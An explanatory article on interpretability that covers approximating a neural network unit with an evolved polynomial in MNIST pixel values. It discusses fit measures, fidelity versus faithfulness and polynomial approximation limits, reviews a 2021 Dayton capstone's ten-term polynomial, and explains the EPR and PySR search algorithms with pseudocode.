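# Approximating a neural network unit with an evolved polynomial in the input pixels

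## What it means to replace a unit with a formula

Interpretability research tries to find out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One approach is to take a single unit of a network, meaning one number that the network computes between input and output, and look for a short formula that gives nearly the same number from the same input. For an image classifier, the formula can be a polynomial in the pixel values. An evolutionary search can find the polynomial's terms by repeatedly altering a population of candidate formulas and keeping the better ones. If the formula is short enough to read and approximates the unit closely enough, a reader can see from it which parts of the image the unit depends on, but a closer approximation tends to require a longer formula.

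### How a small image classifier computes

Handwritten digits are the usual teaching example. MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives it as 784 numbers. The network in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, uses 0 for white, 1 for black and values in between for shades of grey, so a higher number means more ink at that pixel.

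A unit, often called a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation, z. An activation function then turns z into the unit's final value. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps every z to a number between 0 and 1. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, stacking layers of units would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

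The example network in Neural Networks and Deep Learning has 15 hidden units, called "hidden" only because they are neither inputs nor outputs. Each hidden unit takes in all 784 pixels. There are ten output units, one for each digit, and each takes in the 15 hidden values. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value. Training adjusts this small network's 11,935 weights and biases until the outputs come close to the correct labels.

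An output unit never touches the pixels directly, yet its value depends on nothing else. Write x for the list of 784 pixel values and σ for the activation function. The first hidden unit has the value σ(w₁·x + b₁), where w₁·x is its weighted sum, and the other fourteen have the same form. Putting these into an output unit gives

σ( v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v₁₅σ(w₁₅·x + b₁₅) + c ),

which is an expression in x alone. The same substitution works through any number of layers. Every unit, however deep, is a function from 784 numbers to one number, and so it can be a target for curve fitting like any other function.

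Well before anyone fitted formulas to hidden units, researchers treated a unit's value as a meaningful feature and looked for the images that drive it highest. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes this earlier work and gives its own example with digits, where the images that most excite one unit are 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. Such images suggest a description of the unit, but the viewer has to put it into words. A formula gives a value for every image, including images where that value is wrong.

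In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of attempts to recover the algorithms inside networks, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) compare units to the variables of a computer program. The comparison suggests a reason to study single units, since one would want to understand a program's variables before following how they interact. The main difficulty with the comparison, they note, is that many units respond to several unrelated things at once. A short formula for such a unit must either mix unrelated terms or leave out some of the unit's behaviour.

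### Polynomials in pixels

A term is a product of pixel values, each raised to a whole power, times a coefficient. A polynomial is a sum of terms, and its degree is the largest total power in any of them. Let a be the value of a pixel at the centre of the image, b of one near the upper right corner, and c of one just below the centre. Then

p = 0.5a − 1.5b² + 2ac

is a polynomial with three terms and degree 2. If a and c are black and b is white, p is 2.5. If c turns white as well, the last term vanishes and p drops from 2.5 to 0.5, which is the first term alone. Ink at b lowers the value, by 1.5 when the pixel is black but by less than 0.4 when it is mid-grey, because of the square.

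A reader hopes to learn from such a formula that only three of the 784 pixels matter, that ink at b counts against whatever the unit detects, and that a and c act jointly. A list of one weight per pixel could not express the joint term. Pixel c has no effect unless there is ink at a, so the importance of c depends on a.

The pre-activation of a hidden unit in the first layer is already a polynomial of degree 1, with up to 784 pixel terms and a constant. Anyone with the weights can write it down exactly, so a new formula can only shorten it. Approximation in the proper sense applies only to values computed after the first activation function.

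### Fitting to the network and not to the labels

A surrogate is a simpler function fitted to imitate a network or part of one. Building one for a unit involves running a set of images through the trained network, recording the unit's value for each, and searching for a formula that reproduces those values from the pixels. The network does not change. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used the same procedure to train small networks to imitate large ones. They passed data through the large network, collected its scores, and trained the small network on those scores instead of the original labels. They point out that a perfect imitation makes the same mistakes as the original.

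A formula meant to explain the network has to be fitted to the unit's outputs rather than to the true labels. If a classifier mistakes certain sloppy 4s for 9s, a formula for its "9" unit should give high values on those 4s, whereas fitting it to the true labels would push those values down. A hidden unit has no true labels to fit, because nobody has labelled the images with the values it should take.

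*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows with a small example that a formula can match a network's outputs well and still predict the true values worse than a formula fitted directly to them. A network that predicted medical insurance costs accounted for 87% of the variance in the true costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%. A linear formula fitted to the network's outputs accounted for 92% of the variance in those outputs, but only 67% of the variance in the costs. How well a formula matches the network therefore cannot be inferred from how well it predicts the costs, or vice versa.

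Finding a polynomial's coefficients is routine once its terms are fixed, because a product such as ac is just another number to compute for each image. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) treat products of pixel pairs as extra inputs, which reduces the problem to ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum. Choosing a handful of terms is much harder. With 784 pixels, there are 308,505 possible terms of degree 2 or less, counting the constant, and about 81 million of degree 3 or less.

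The recorded value can also be either the unit's pre-activation or its activated value. A sigmoid unit with pre-activation 5 has the value 0.993, and one with pre-activation 10 has the value 0.99995, so this large difference in pre-activation has little effect on a fit to activated values. Ba and Caruana give a similar example for softmax, the function that turns a classifier's output pre-activations into probabilities that add up to one. Pre-activations of 10, 20 and 30 produce exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10. In their experiments, fitting to the values before softmax worked better than the alternatives they tried. Pre-activations also suit polynomials better, because polynomials are unbounded and need many terms to imitate the flat stretches of a sigmoid.

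One reason to approximate the activated value is that the rest of the network uses only that value. After a ReLU, pre-activations of −0.1 and −8 both become 0, so a formula that distinguishes them uses terms on a difference that has no effect downstream. Either target is defensible, but scores on one are not comparable with scores on the other, so it matters which target a published score refers to.

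### Measuring the fit

Suppose a unit takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four images, and two surrogates are meant to match it. Surrogate B always outputs twice the value of surrogate A.

| Image | Unit | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| **Mean squared error** | | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| **Fraction of variance unexplained** | | 0.14 | 3 |
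| **R²** | | 0.86 | −2 |
| **Correlation r** | | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between surrogate and unit. For A the differences are 0, 1, 0 and −1, which gives 0.5. Whether 0.5 is small depends on how much the unit varies. The unit's values have a mean of 3 and a variance (the average squared distance from that mean) of 3.5. Dividing the error by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained, 0.5/3.5 or about 0.14, and R² is 1 minus that fraction. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always returned the mean would have an R² of 0. R² has no lower limit and can be negative, as it is for B.

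The correlation r measures how well two sets of values follow one straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not depend on the line's offset or the size of its slope, so doubling every value leaves it unchanged. A surrogate can therefore have a high r and still be badly wrong about the unit's actual values. After the best possible rescaling and shift, the surrogate's R² equals the square of r, here 0.89. Reporting r alone in effect assumes that this correction has been made.

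All these numbers also depend on the inputs used to compute them. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear surrogate for a network that predicted Californian house prices had an R² against the network of about 0.65 for the middle of the income range and 0.29 for the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether the surrogate reflects what the network computes, including on inputs and under interventions not used to fit it.

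The literature uses these words more loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats both as names for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour, and it equates faithfulness with closeness of approximation when the explanation can simulate the model's output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that surrogates are commonly evaluated by comparing outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state the assumption behind this practice, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

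That assumption can fail. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every image of a collection and a unit's value is twice the left one, the formula "twice the right one" has an R² of exactly 1 on that collection but uses the wrong pixel. Changing only the left pixel would reveal the error, but the two pixels never differ in the collection. Real neighbouring pixels are only similar, which makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. The same problem can arise in much larger systems, such as when one language model is used to explain another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) separates agreement on outputs from agreement on which parts of the input drive them, and identifies high agreement on the first with low agreement on the second as a critical failure.

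A surrogate is unlikely to be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must lose some information because it is an approximation, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample to disprove it. Several later experiments test faithfulness by altering a network or its inputs.

### Why polynomials, and what the theorem leaves open

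In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that for any continuous function on a closed interval, some polynomial stays within any chosen tolerance of it over the whole interval. Marshall Stone later extended the result to functions of many variables on closed, bounded regions. The result applies to a network's units because weighted sums, sigmoids and ReLUs are all continuous, and so is any function built from them. The pixel values of a 784-pixel grey image, each between 0 and 1, also fill a closed, bounded region, a cube with 784 dimensions. For every unit, there is therefore a polynomial that approximates it as closely as desired on every possible grey image of that size. Polynomials also need only addition and multiplication, and a person can inspect their terms one at a time, so they seem a natural first choice.

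The theorem puts no limit on the number of terms, though, and there are reasons to expect many. One is the kink in the ReLU. Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, cites the classical result that approximating even a single ReLU to within an error ε takes a polynomial of degree on the order of 1/ε, so that halving the permitted error roughly doubles the degree. (Ratios of two polynomials do far better, with a degree that grows only as the square of the logarithm of 1/ε.)

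The other reason is the number of inputs. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that a network with n sigmoid units can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions of d variables with a squared error that falls in proportion to 1/n. For sums of n functions fixed in advance, such as polynomial terms, the worst-case squared error shrinks no faster than (1/n)^(2/d). With 784 pixels the exponent is 1/392, so halving that bound requires multiplying the number of terms by 2³⁹², or roughly 10¹¹⁸. The bound applies to the hardest functions in the class and to terms fixed in advance, whereas a search chooses its terms to suit one unit. A given unit could still have a short polynomial approximation, but the general theory gives no reason to expect one, so finding it would be a discovery about that particular unit.

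The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside the region. For a single ReLU, max(0, z), with z spread evenly between −1 and 1, the quadratic with the smallest mean squared error is about 0.094 + 0.5z + 0.469z². Its R² is 0.99, so even a polynomial of very low degree can fit well on average. But the fit is poor outside that range. At z = 3 the ReLU gives 3 and the quadratic gives 5.8, and at z = −10 the ReLU gives 0 and the quadratic gives about 42.

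Outside the range of the training data, a polynomial generally diverges from the unit it approximates. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and applies a single linear formula with a constant within each. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that, along any straight line out from the origin, such a network's output soon becomes linear once the line leaves the range of the training data. A polynomial of degree 2 or more keeps curving in almost every direction. Sigmoid units also diverge from polynomials, because they level off where polynomials grow without limit.

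Every image lies inside the cube, but the theorem concerns the best polynomial for the whole cube, and handwritten digits occupy only a tiny part of it. A fit to digit images therefore produces a different polynomial. The corners of the images, for example, are always blank, so a term in a corner pixel can take any coefficient without changing the R² on MNIST. If an image is inverted, its corners are no longer blank, and that coefficient affects the polynomial's output.

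## A ten-term polynomial for a digit classifier (Dayton, 2021)

In the spring of 2021 Zachary Rowland, a student at the University of Dayton in Ohio, evolved a polynomial that imitates a neural network trained on MNIST. The polynomial has ten terms and degree five, and it uses eight of the 784 input pixels. Its values correlate with the network's at nearly 0.8. Rowland found it by repeatedly mutating a group of candidate polynomials and selecting among them. The work was a capstone project mentored by Matthew Clark of the technology company Galois, and Rowland described it on a short web page, *Deriving Multi-layer Scaffolding of Compositional Neural Networks from Existing, Monolithic Networks*. The project is an early and very small example of replacing a network with a formula, and it reports only this one polynomial.

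### From one large network to composed parts

The title describes a larger plan than Rowland carries out. A monolithic network is one that engineers train and use as a single block, and a compositional network consists of parts with separate jobs. Rowland does not define "multi-layer scaffolding", but it most naturally means a layered framework that holds such parts together. The parts would come from an existing network, and each could be a small polynomial that stands in for one piece of it. Rowland presents only one polynomial and does not combine several into a working network.

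At about the same time, Pan and Rajan (2020) were also trying to split up networks. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, they compare a trained network to a monolithic computer program, which is hard to change until programmers break it into modules. They split classifiers, including MNIST ones, into one module per class, and could then reuse or swap the modules without retraining while matching the original network's accuracy. The modules are still pieces of neural network, so the split makes a classifier easier to modify, but no part of it becomes short enough to read. Rowland's polynomial is short enough, but there is no evidence that it could replace part of a working classifier.

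Clark's employer, Galois, had a practical interest in formulas. ExecutiveBiz's *Air Force Research Lab Vet Matthew Clark Joins Galois as Principal Scientist* reports that he joined the company to work on the design and assurance of cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as drones. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on the safety of such machines when they rely on machine learning. One of its aims is to create symbolic representations of learned controllers so that engineers can formally verify their behavior. Rowland does not mention that project, so any connection is a guess.

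Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, would require much more than a good correlation. A proof about a polynomial applies to the network only if someone can bound the largest difference between the two. A correlation averages over many images, so it can be high even if the error on one of them is huge.

### What a correlation of nearly 0.8 amounts to

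Even with the best rescaling and shift, the polynomial's R² is at most 0.8², or 0.64, so it leaves at least 36% of the variance in the network's output unexplained. Its typical error is therefore about 60% (√0.36) of the output's standard deviation, compared with 100% for always guessing the average.

How serious such an error is depends on what the polynomial imitates. Suppose the target is the output unit for one digit, and this unit is close to 1 on a tenth of the images and close to 0 on the rest. Of 1,000 images, the network then assigns 100 to the digit. An imitation that picked out 80 of those and wrongly added 20 others would have a correlation of 0.78 with the unit. It would agree with the network on 96% of all images but miss a fifth of the 100 that the network assigns to the digit.

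If the target is a pre-activation, which varies continuously, the same correlation could also mean that the polynomial separates the digit from the other nine fairly well but tracks none of the variation among images of that digit. Or it could mean that the polynomial tracks this variation but separates the digit from the others poorly. A single correlation over all the images cannot distinguish these cases, but separate correlations for each digit could.

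Later work suggests that formulas about as long as Rowland's polynomial can capture a good deal about handwritten digits. *SymbolNet* (2024) describes a method that learns ten formulas, one per digit, which classify MNIST images directly. Ten formulas with a mean complexity of 90, a measure of a formula's length, reached 80% accuracy. Reaching 90% took a mean complexity of around 300. Rowland's polynomial, written out in full, has at most 119 numbers, pixels and operation signs, which is about as long as one formula from the smaller set, though the two counts may differ in detail.

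### How many terms there are to choose from

Eight pixels are about 1% of the 784 in an image. The restriction makes a formula easier to read, and it also shrinks the number of terms that the formula could contain. For n pixels and a degree of at most d, the number of possible terms, counting the constant, is

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! · d!).

The formula holds because each term corresponds to one way of distributing d tokens among n + 1 boxes. Each pixel has a box, and the number of tokens in it is the pixel's power. The last box holds the tokens left over when the term's degree is below d. If the boxes are in a row, n dividers separate them, so the tokens and dividers fill n + d positions, and choosing which d positions hold tokens determines the term. With two pixels, a and b, and a maximum degree of 2, the formula gives 4!/(2! · 2!) = 6, and the six terms are 1, a, b, a², ab and b².

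For eight pixels and degree five, the count is 13!/(8! · 5!) = 1,287. For all 784 pixels, it is 789 · 788 · 787 · 786 · 785 / 120, or about 2.5 trillion.

| Highest degree allowed | Terms over 8 pixels | Terms over 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 785 |
| 2 | 45 | 308,505 |
| 3 | 165 | about 81 million |
| 4 | 495 | about 16 billion |
| 5 | 1,287 | about 2.5 trillion |

Ordinary least squares can handle 1,287 terms on a laptop but not 2.5 trillion, whose values for a single image would take up about ten terabytes. The hard part of Rowland's problem was therefore to find eight good pixels and discard nearly all the terms that can be built from them. There are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick eight pixels out of 784, and for each of them about 3 × 10²⁴ ways to pick ten terms out of 1,287. This makes roughly 10⁴³ possible structures, not counting the choice of coefficients.

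Rowland describes the technique as "optimally compressing" a network. "Optimal" can describe the aim of the search, but no search can examine more than a tiny fraction of 10⁴³ structures, so the polynomial it returned has not been proven optimal. A better one with the same number of terms and pixels may well exist.

Rowland's eight pixels give only 1,287 terms, so anyone with the network could fit them all by least squares. No ten-term polynomial of degree five over those pixels can have a higher R² on the same images than that fit. If the full fit's R² were also near 0.64, the choice of pixels would be the limiting factor, and adding terms would be pointless. If it were 0.85, the restriction to ten terms would account for much of the error.

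### What a reader could learn from it

In a polynomial of degree five, a single term can multiply up to five pixel values. The product of five values is close to zero unless all five pixels are dark. Five mid-grey pixels with the value 0.5, for example, give only about 0.03. With a positive coefficient, such a term detects ink in five places at once, for instance along a single stroke.

The exact powers are less reliable. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, with values near 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power does not change it. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a²b, ab³ and ab would be the same term, and the 1,287 terms would reduce to 219 different ones. Such terms differ only because of grey pixels, which occur mainly at the edges of strokes. A reader who sees a³b² in a formula can reasonably conclude that a and b act together, but not that the exponents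 3 and 2 are meaningful.

The choice of pixels is also partly arbitrary. A pen stroke in MNIST is usually a few pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels tend to be dark or light together. Suppose that a unit's value is the sum of two neighbouring pixels, which vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A formula that uses only one of them, left or right, then has a correlation of 0.97 with the unit. Adding the other pixel would explain only the remaining 5% of the variance. A search that favours short formulas will tend to keep only one, and which one it keeps may be due to chance.

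If each of the eight pixels had three neighbours that could replace it with almost no effect on the fit, there would be 4⁸, or 65,536, formulas that fit nearly equally well. All of them would use pixels from the same eight small areas of the image, so it is safer to interpret the formula in terms of areas than individual pixels. Running the search several times would test even that interpretation. If the selected pixels fell in the same areas each time, the areas would probably be meaningful. If they moved around the image, the formula would be one of many unrelated summaries of the same output.

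The network may still use the 776 pixels missing from the polynomial. An ordinary fully connected network has a weight for every pixel, and a short formula can leave out a pixel that influences the output, because its neighbours supply most of the same information.

Eight fixed pixels are still a severe restriction, since two images that agree on all eight get the same value however much they differ elsewhere. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) reports that a linear predictor trained on 6,000 images classified 94.8% of MNIST test images correctly using a median of only ten pixels per image, compared with 94.2% for an ordinary four-layer network. But the method picks a separate set of pixels for each image, so the selection itself carries information about the image that a single polynomial over eight fixed pixels can't use.

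### What the description leaves out

Rowland does not appear to have published a longer report, a poster or the code. The description is only a few sentences long and omits the network's layers, activation function and accuracy. It also does not identify the unit. Rowland writes that the polynomial approximates "the behavior of the original neural network", but a polynomial produces one number and a digit classifier normally has ten outputs. The target may have been the output unit for one digit, before or after its activation function, or a hidden unit. The network may also have had only one output. A first-layer pre-activation seems unlikely because it is already an exact polynomial of degree 1, so there would be little reason to use terms up to degree five.

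*SPINE* (Grover, Tapase and colleagues, 2021), published later the same year, gives a fuller account of a similar experiment. Its surrogate imitates the output unit for the digit 0 in a ReLU network with layers of 784, 289, 49 and 10 units, with the final softmax removed. The surrogate combines 1,024 linear functions of the pixels by taking approximate minimums and maximums. Grover, Tapase and colleagues fitted it on the MNIST training images and measured its error on the test images, with ten runs for each setting. The mean squared error ranged from 0.015 to 0.060, depending on how they grouped the functions. These errors depend on the unit's scale, which prevents a direct comparison with a correlation of 0.8. The surrogate also has about 800,000 adjustable numbers, more than three times as many as the network itself, and nobody could read it as Rowland hoped to read a polynomial.

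Rowland does not state whether the correlation was measured on images that the search had not used. If the search used all 60,000 training images, this probably matters little, because a formula with ten coefficients is unlikely to overfit that many. If it scored candidates on only a few hundred images to save time, it could easily have chosen a formula that happened to fit those images. Rowland also does not give the number of runs. Evolutionary search is random, so the method is more reliable if most runs reach a correlation of nearly 0.8 than if that was the best of fifty.

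The most important omission is a comparison with a linear formula. A weighted sum of the same eight pixels plus a constant has nine coefficients, against ten in Rowland's polynomial, so the two are about equally long. If the weighted sum reached a correlation of 0.75, the products and powers would add little, but they would be the interesting part of the result if it reached only 0.5. The fairest test would choose eight pixels specifically for the linear formula, because the pixels that work best in products may not work best in a sum.

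Degree five may not have been necessary. Belrose and Rigg found that polynomials of degree 2 account for over 95% of the variance in a small MNIST network's outputs on artificial images that resemble MNIST. Those polynomials use every pixel and have more than 300,000 coefficients, and Rowland's network may have been quite different. Still, the comparison suggests that the missing 36% is due more to the limit of eight pixels and ten terms than to too low a degree.

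## How an evolutionary search grows a polynomial

A search for a polynomial must choose the terms and their coefficients. Least squares finds the coefficients, so the evolutionary part mostly chooses the terms. Rowland's page gives few details of the search that produced the ten-term polynomial, but two published algorithms show how such a search can work. Evolutionary polynomial regression (EPR) comes from hydraulic engineering and evolves polynomials and closely related formulas. PySR is an open-source program that evolves formulas of almost any kind.

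The idea of growing polynomials by selection is older than both. Alexey Ivakhnenko developed the group method of data handling in Kyiv in the late 1960s. It fits a quadratic polynomial to the target for each pair of inputs. The quadratics that do best on held-back data become the inputs of a second layer, which pairs them again, and so on until the error on the held-back data stops falling. Each layer doubles the degree. The method selects polynomials but does not mutate them. With 784 pixels, its first layer would need 306,936 fits.

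Random variation came from genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in a 1992 book of that name. Genetic programming stores a formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the ends. It can change a formula by altering one branch, or combine two formulas by swapping branches. *An evolutionary multiobjective strategy for the effective management of groundwater resources* (Giustolisi, Doglioni and colleagues, 2008) classifies EPR as a form of genetic programming, although EPR does not use trees.

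### Evolving the exponents

Davidson, Savic and Walters (2003), in *Symbolic and numerical regression*, had already combined genetic programming with least squares to build polynomials. Giustolisi and Savic (2006), in *A symbolic data-driven technique based on evolutionary polynomial regression*, replaced the trees with something simpler, a table of whole numbers. Each row of the table is a term, each column is an input, and each entry is the power of that input in that term. The earlier example p = 0.5a − 1.5b² + 2ac has this table:

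| Term | Power of a | Power of b | Power of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b² | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ac | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any number to the power of zero is 1, so a zero removes an input from a term. The table does not contain the coefficients 0.5, −1.5 and 2. EPR computes the value of every row for every data point, then uses least squares to find the coefficients and a constant. A genetic algorithm compares the tables by how well they fit, recombines the better ones, and changes some of their entries. If a change turns b² into b, the next least-squares fit adjusts all three coefficients. The algorithm therefore compares tables using the best coefficients and constant for each, so a poor choice of these numbers cannot make it reject a good set of terms.

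The user chooses which powers to allow and how many terms a formula may have. The powers can be negative, so the results are not always strictly polynomials. The user can also require positive coefficients. Giustolisi and colleagues recommend this for environmental data, where negative coefficients often only cancel errors in a particular data set. Requiring positive coefficients would be a poor choice for a classifier's unit, because ink in the wrong place should lower the unit's value.

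In *Data Mining for Management and Rehabilitation of Water Systems*, Giustolisi, Savic and Laucelli (2004) used EPR to predict bursts in water pipes. They grouped 92,701 British pipes by age and diameter, and gave EPR six candidate inputs for predicting the number of bursts in each group, far fewer than the 784 pixels available to a polynomial for a network unit. The search kept four of the inputs and returned a single term, with an R² of 0.92. In that term, bursts increase with age and total length and decrease with diameter, and an engineer can compare each of these effects with what is known about pipes.

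The table becomes unwieldy for images. Ten terms over 784 pixels need 7,840 entries, nearly all of which must be zero. If a program filled the table at random with the powers 0, 1 and 2, a typical term would multiply more than 500 pixels together and equal zero on almost every digit. A search over pixels therefore has to start from very short terms, which are easier to store as lists of the pixels they contain.

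### PySR's loop

PySR evolves expression trees, so it can return sines and quotients as well as polynomials. If the user allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, every formula it produces is a polynomial. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) describes PySR's core as a loop that evolves, simplifies and optimizes formulas in several populations. The settings given here are the current defaults in PySR's *API Reference*, and some differ from those in the 2023 paper.

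PySR starts with 31 populations of 27 formulas each. To choose a parent, it holds a tournament in which it draws 15 formulas at random from one population and ranks them by fitness. The best one wins with probability 0.982. If it does not win, the second best has the same chance, and so on down the ranking. PySR copies the winner and makes one random change to the copy, such as adding or deleting a piece of the tree, rearranging a branch, replacing an operation, or switching one input for another. In about 2.6% of cases, it instead performs a crossover, picking two parents and swapping branches between them. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, so even a good formula eventually disappears unless its descendants keep winning tournaments.

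After several hundred rounds of this, PySR simplifies the formulas, for example by merging 2 + 3 into 5. Simplifying after every change would be a mistake, because a redundant formula can lead to a useful one. The formula x₁x₂ − x₁x₂ equals zero, but replacing the second x₂ with x₃ turns it into x₁x₂ − x₁x₃.

PySR then adjusts the constants in some of the formulas with a standard numerical optimizer. Without this step, a formula with the right structure but the wrong constants would lose its tournaments. *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* (Kubalík and Babuška, 2025) lists the difficulty of tuning constants by mutation alone among the main drawbacks of pure genetic programming. A polynomial's coefficients are easier to find than constants inside a sine or an exponential, and least squares finds them in one step.

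PySR keeps a "hall of fame" with the most accurate formula found so far at each level of complexity, which is by default the number of operations, inputs and constants in a formula. At the end of each iteration, it copies some of these formulas into the populations, along with a few from other populations. A default run of 100 iterations tries a few million formulas.

The hall of fame provides the Pareto front, which is the set of formulas that no other formula beats on both simplicity and accuracy. To help the user choose among them, PySR gives each formula a score. If a formula has loss L and complexity C, and the next simpler one on the front has loss L′ and complexity C′, the score is

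(ln L′ − ln L) / (C − C′).

This is the proportional drop in the loss for each added unit of complexity. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* gives an example with five inputs, where the true formula is x₀² + 2.5382·cos(x₃) − 0.5:

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| x₀² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| x₀² + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
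| x₀² + 2.46·cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| the true formula | 10 | 0 | infinite |

The second score, for instance, is ln(42.35/3.44)/2, or about 1.26. By default, PySR first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss, then picks the formula with the highest score from the rest. Here only the true formula remains after the first step.

### A version for polynomials only

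The two algorithms combine easily. The version below borrows its populations, tournaments and migration from PySR and its use of least squares from EPR.

A term is a list of pixels, each with a whole-number power. A candidate is a set of at most M terms, each of degree D or less.

fit(candidate):
    compute the value of every term on every image
    find the constant and the coefficients by least squares
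    return the mean squared error against the unit's values

create K populations of N random candidates with one or two short terms
fit every candidate
front[m] = best candidate so far with m terms, for m = 0 to M

repeat R times:
    for each population:
        repeat S times:
            parent = winner of a tournament among a few random members
            with a small probability:
                other = winner of a second tournament
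                child = random selection of terms from parent and other
            otherwise:
                child = copy of parent with one random change:
                    add a term, or drop one
                    add a pixel to a term, or remove one
                    swap a pixel for another
                    raise or lower a power
            merge identical terms
            if child has more than M terms or a degree above D: skip it
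            fit(child)
            put child in place of the oldest member
            update front
    copy a few candidates from front into every population

return front
```

The program returns a list of polynomials, one for each number of terms, and a person still has to choose one of them.

### A unit with two pixels

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each pixel is white (0) or black (1) and all four combinations are equally common. The unit outputs 1 if both pixels are black and 0 otherwise. The table compares this output with the best linear formula and with the product of the pixels.

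| x₁ | x₂ | Unit | −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The search might begin with a constant. The best constant is the unit's mean, 0.25, and its mean squared error is the unit's variance, (3 · 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.1875. Adding x₁ as a term gives 0.5x₁, which is exact when x₁ is white and off by 0.5 when x₁ is black, so the error falls to 0.125. If the next change adds x₂ as a separate term, least squares gives −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is off by 0.25 on all four inputs and has an error of 0.0625. Its R² is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875, or 2/3, and r is about 0.82. If a further change then adds the term x₁x₂, least squares gives it a coefficient of 1 and sets the constant and the other coefficients to zero, and the error falls to zero. With luck, the search would reach this formula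 sooner by multiplying the existing term x₁ by x₂.

The linear formula has a slightly higher correlation than the one Rowland reports, but it misdescribes the unit. Blackening x₁ raises the unit's value by 1 if x₂ is black and has no effect if x₂ is white, whereas in the formula it always raises the value by 0.5. The unit detects a combination of two pixels, but a reader of the formula would conclude that each pixel contributes separately. A correlation of 0.82 is therefore not evidence that the search has found the most important term.

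An error of zero does not determine which pixels belong in the formula. If a third pixel, x₃, has the same value as x₁ in every image, then x₂x₃ also has an error of zero, and so does any mixture such as 0.3x₁x₂ + 0.7x₂x₃. Least squares has no unique solution for the weights in the mixture, and x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ are equally long, so a preference for shorter formulas cannot settle the choice between them. The search returns one or the other depending on which it tries first. Only an image in which x₁ and x₃ differ could distinguish them, as with the two equal neighbouring pixels discussed earlier.

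The product can also fail on inputs the search never saw, even though it uses the right pixels. At the grey input (0.5, 0.5), the unit gives ReLU(0) = 0 and the product gives 0.25. The two agree whenever at least one pixel is pure black or pure white, and differ otherwise. If all shades of grey were equally common, the product's R² would be 0.8 instead of 1. Fitting the polynomial to grey images would raise the R², but no polynomial could reproduce the ReLU's kink exactly.

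### Penalties, fitness measures and seeds

In genetic programming, formulas tend to grow without getting much better, a problem known as bloat. The simplest remedy is to add a fixed penalty for length to the error. Suppose the penalty in the two-pixel example is 0.04 per coefficient. The total is then 0.125 + 0.04 = 0.165 for the formula 0.5x₁ and 0.0625 + 0.12 = 0.1825 for the linear formula, which has three coefficients. Until the search finds the product, it will select 0.5x₁, which leaves out x₂. With a penalty of 0.03 it would select the linear formula, and the data don't show which penalty is right.

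A search that keeps a Pareto front doesn't need to fix the penalty in advance. The version of EPR that Giustolisi and colleagues describe simultaneously minimizes the unexplained variance, the number of coefficients, and the number of times inputs appear in the formula. PySR sets its fixed penalty to zero by default and uses an adaptive one, which lowers a formula's fitness if the population already contains many formulas of the same complexity. This stops long formulas from crowding out short ones, or the reverse.

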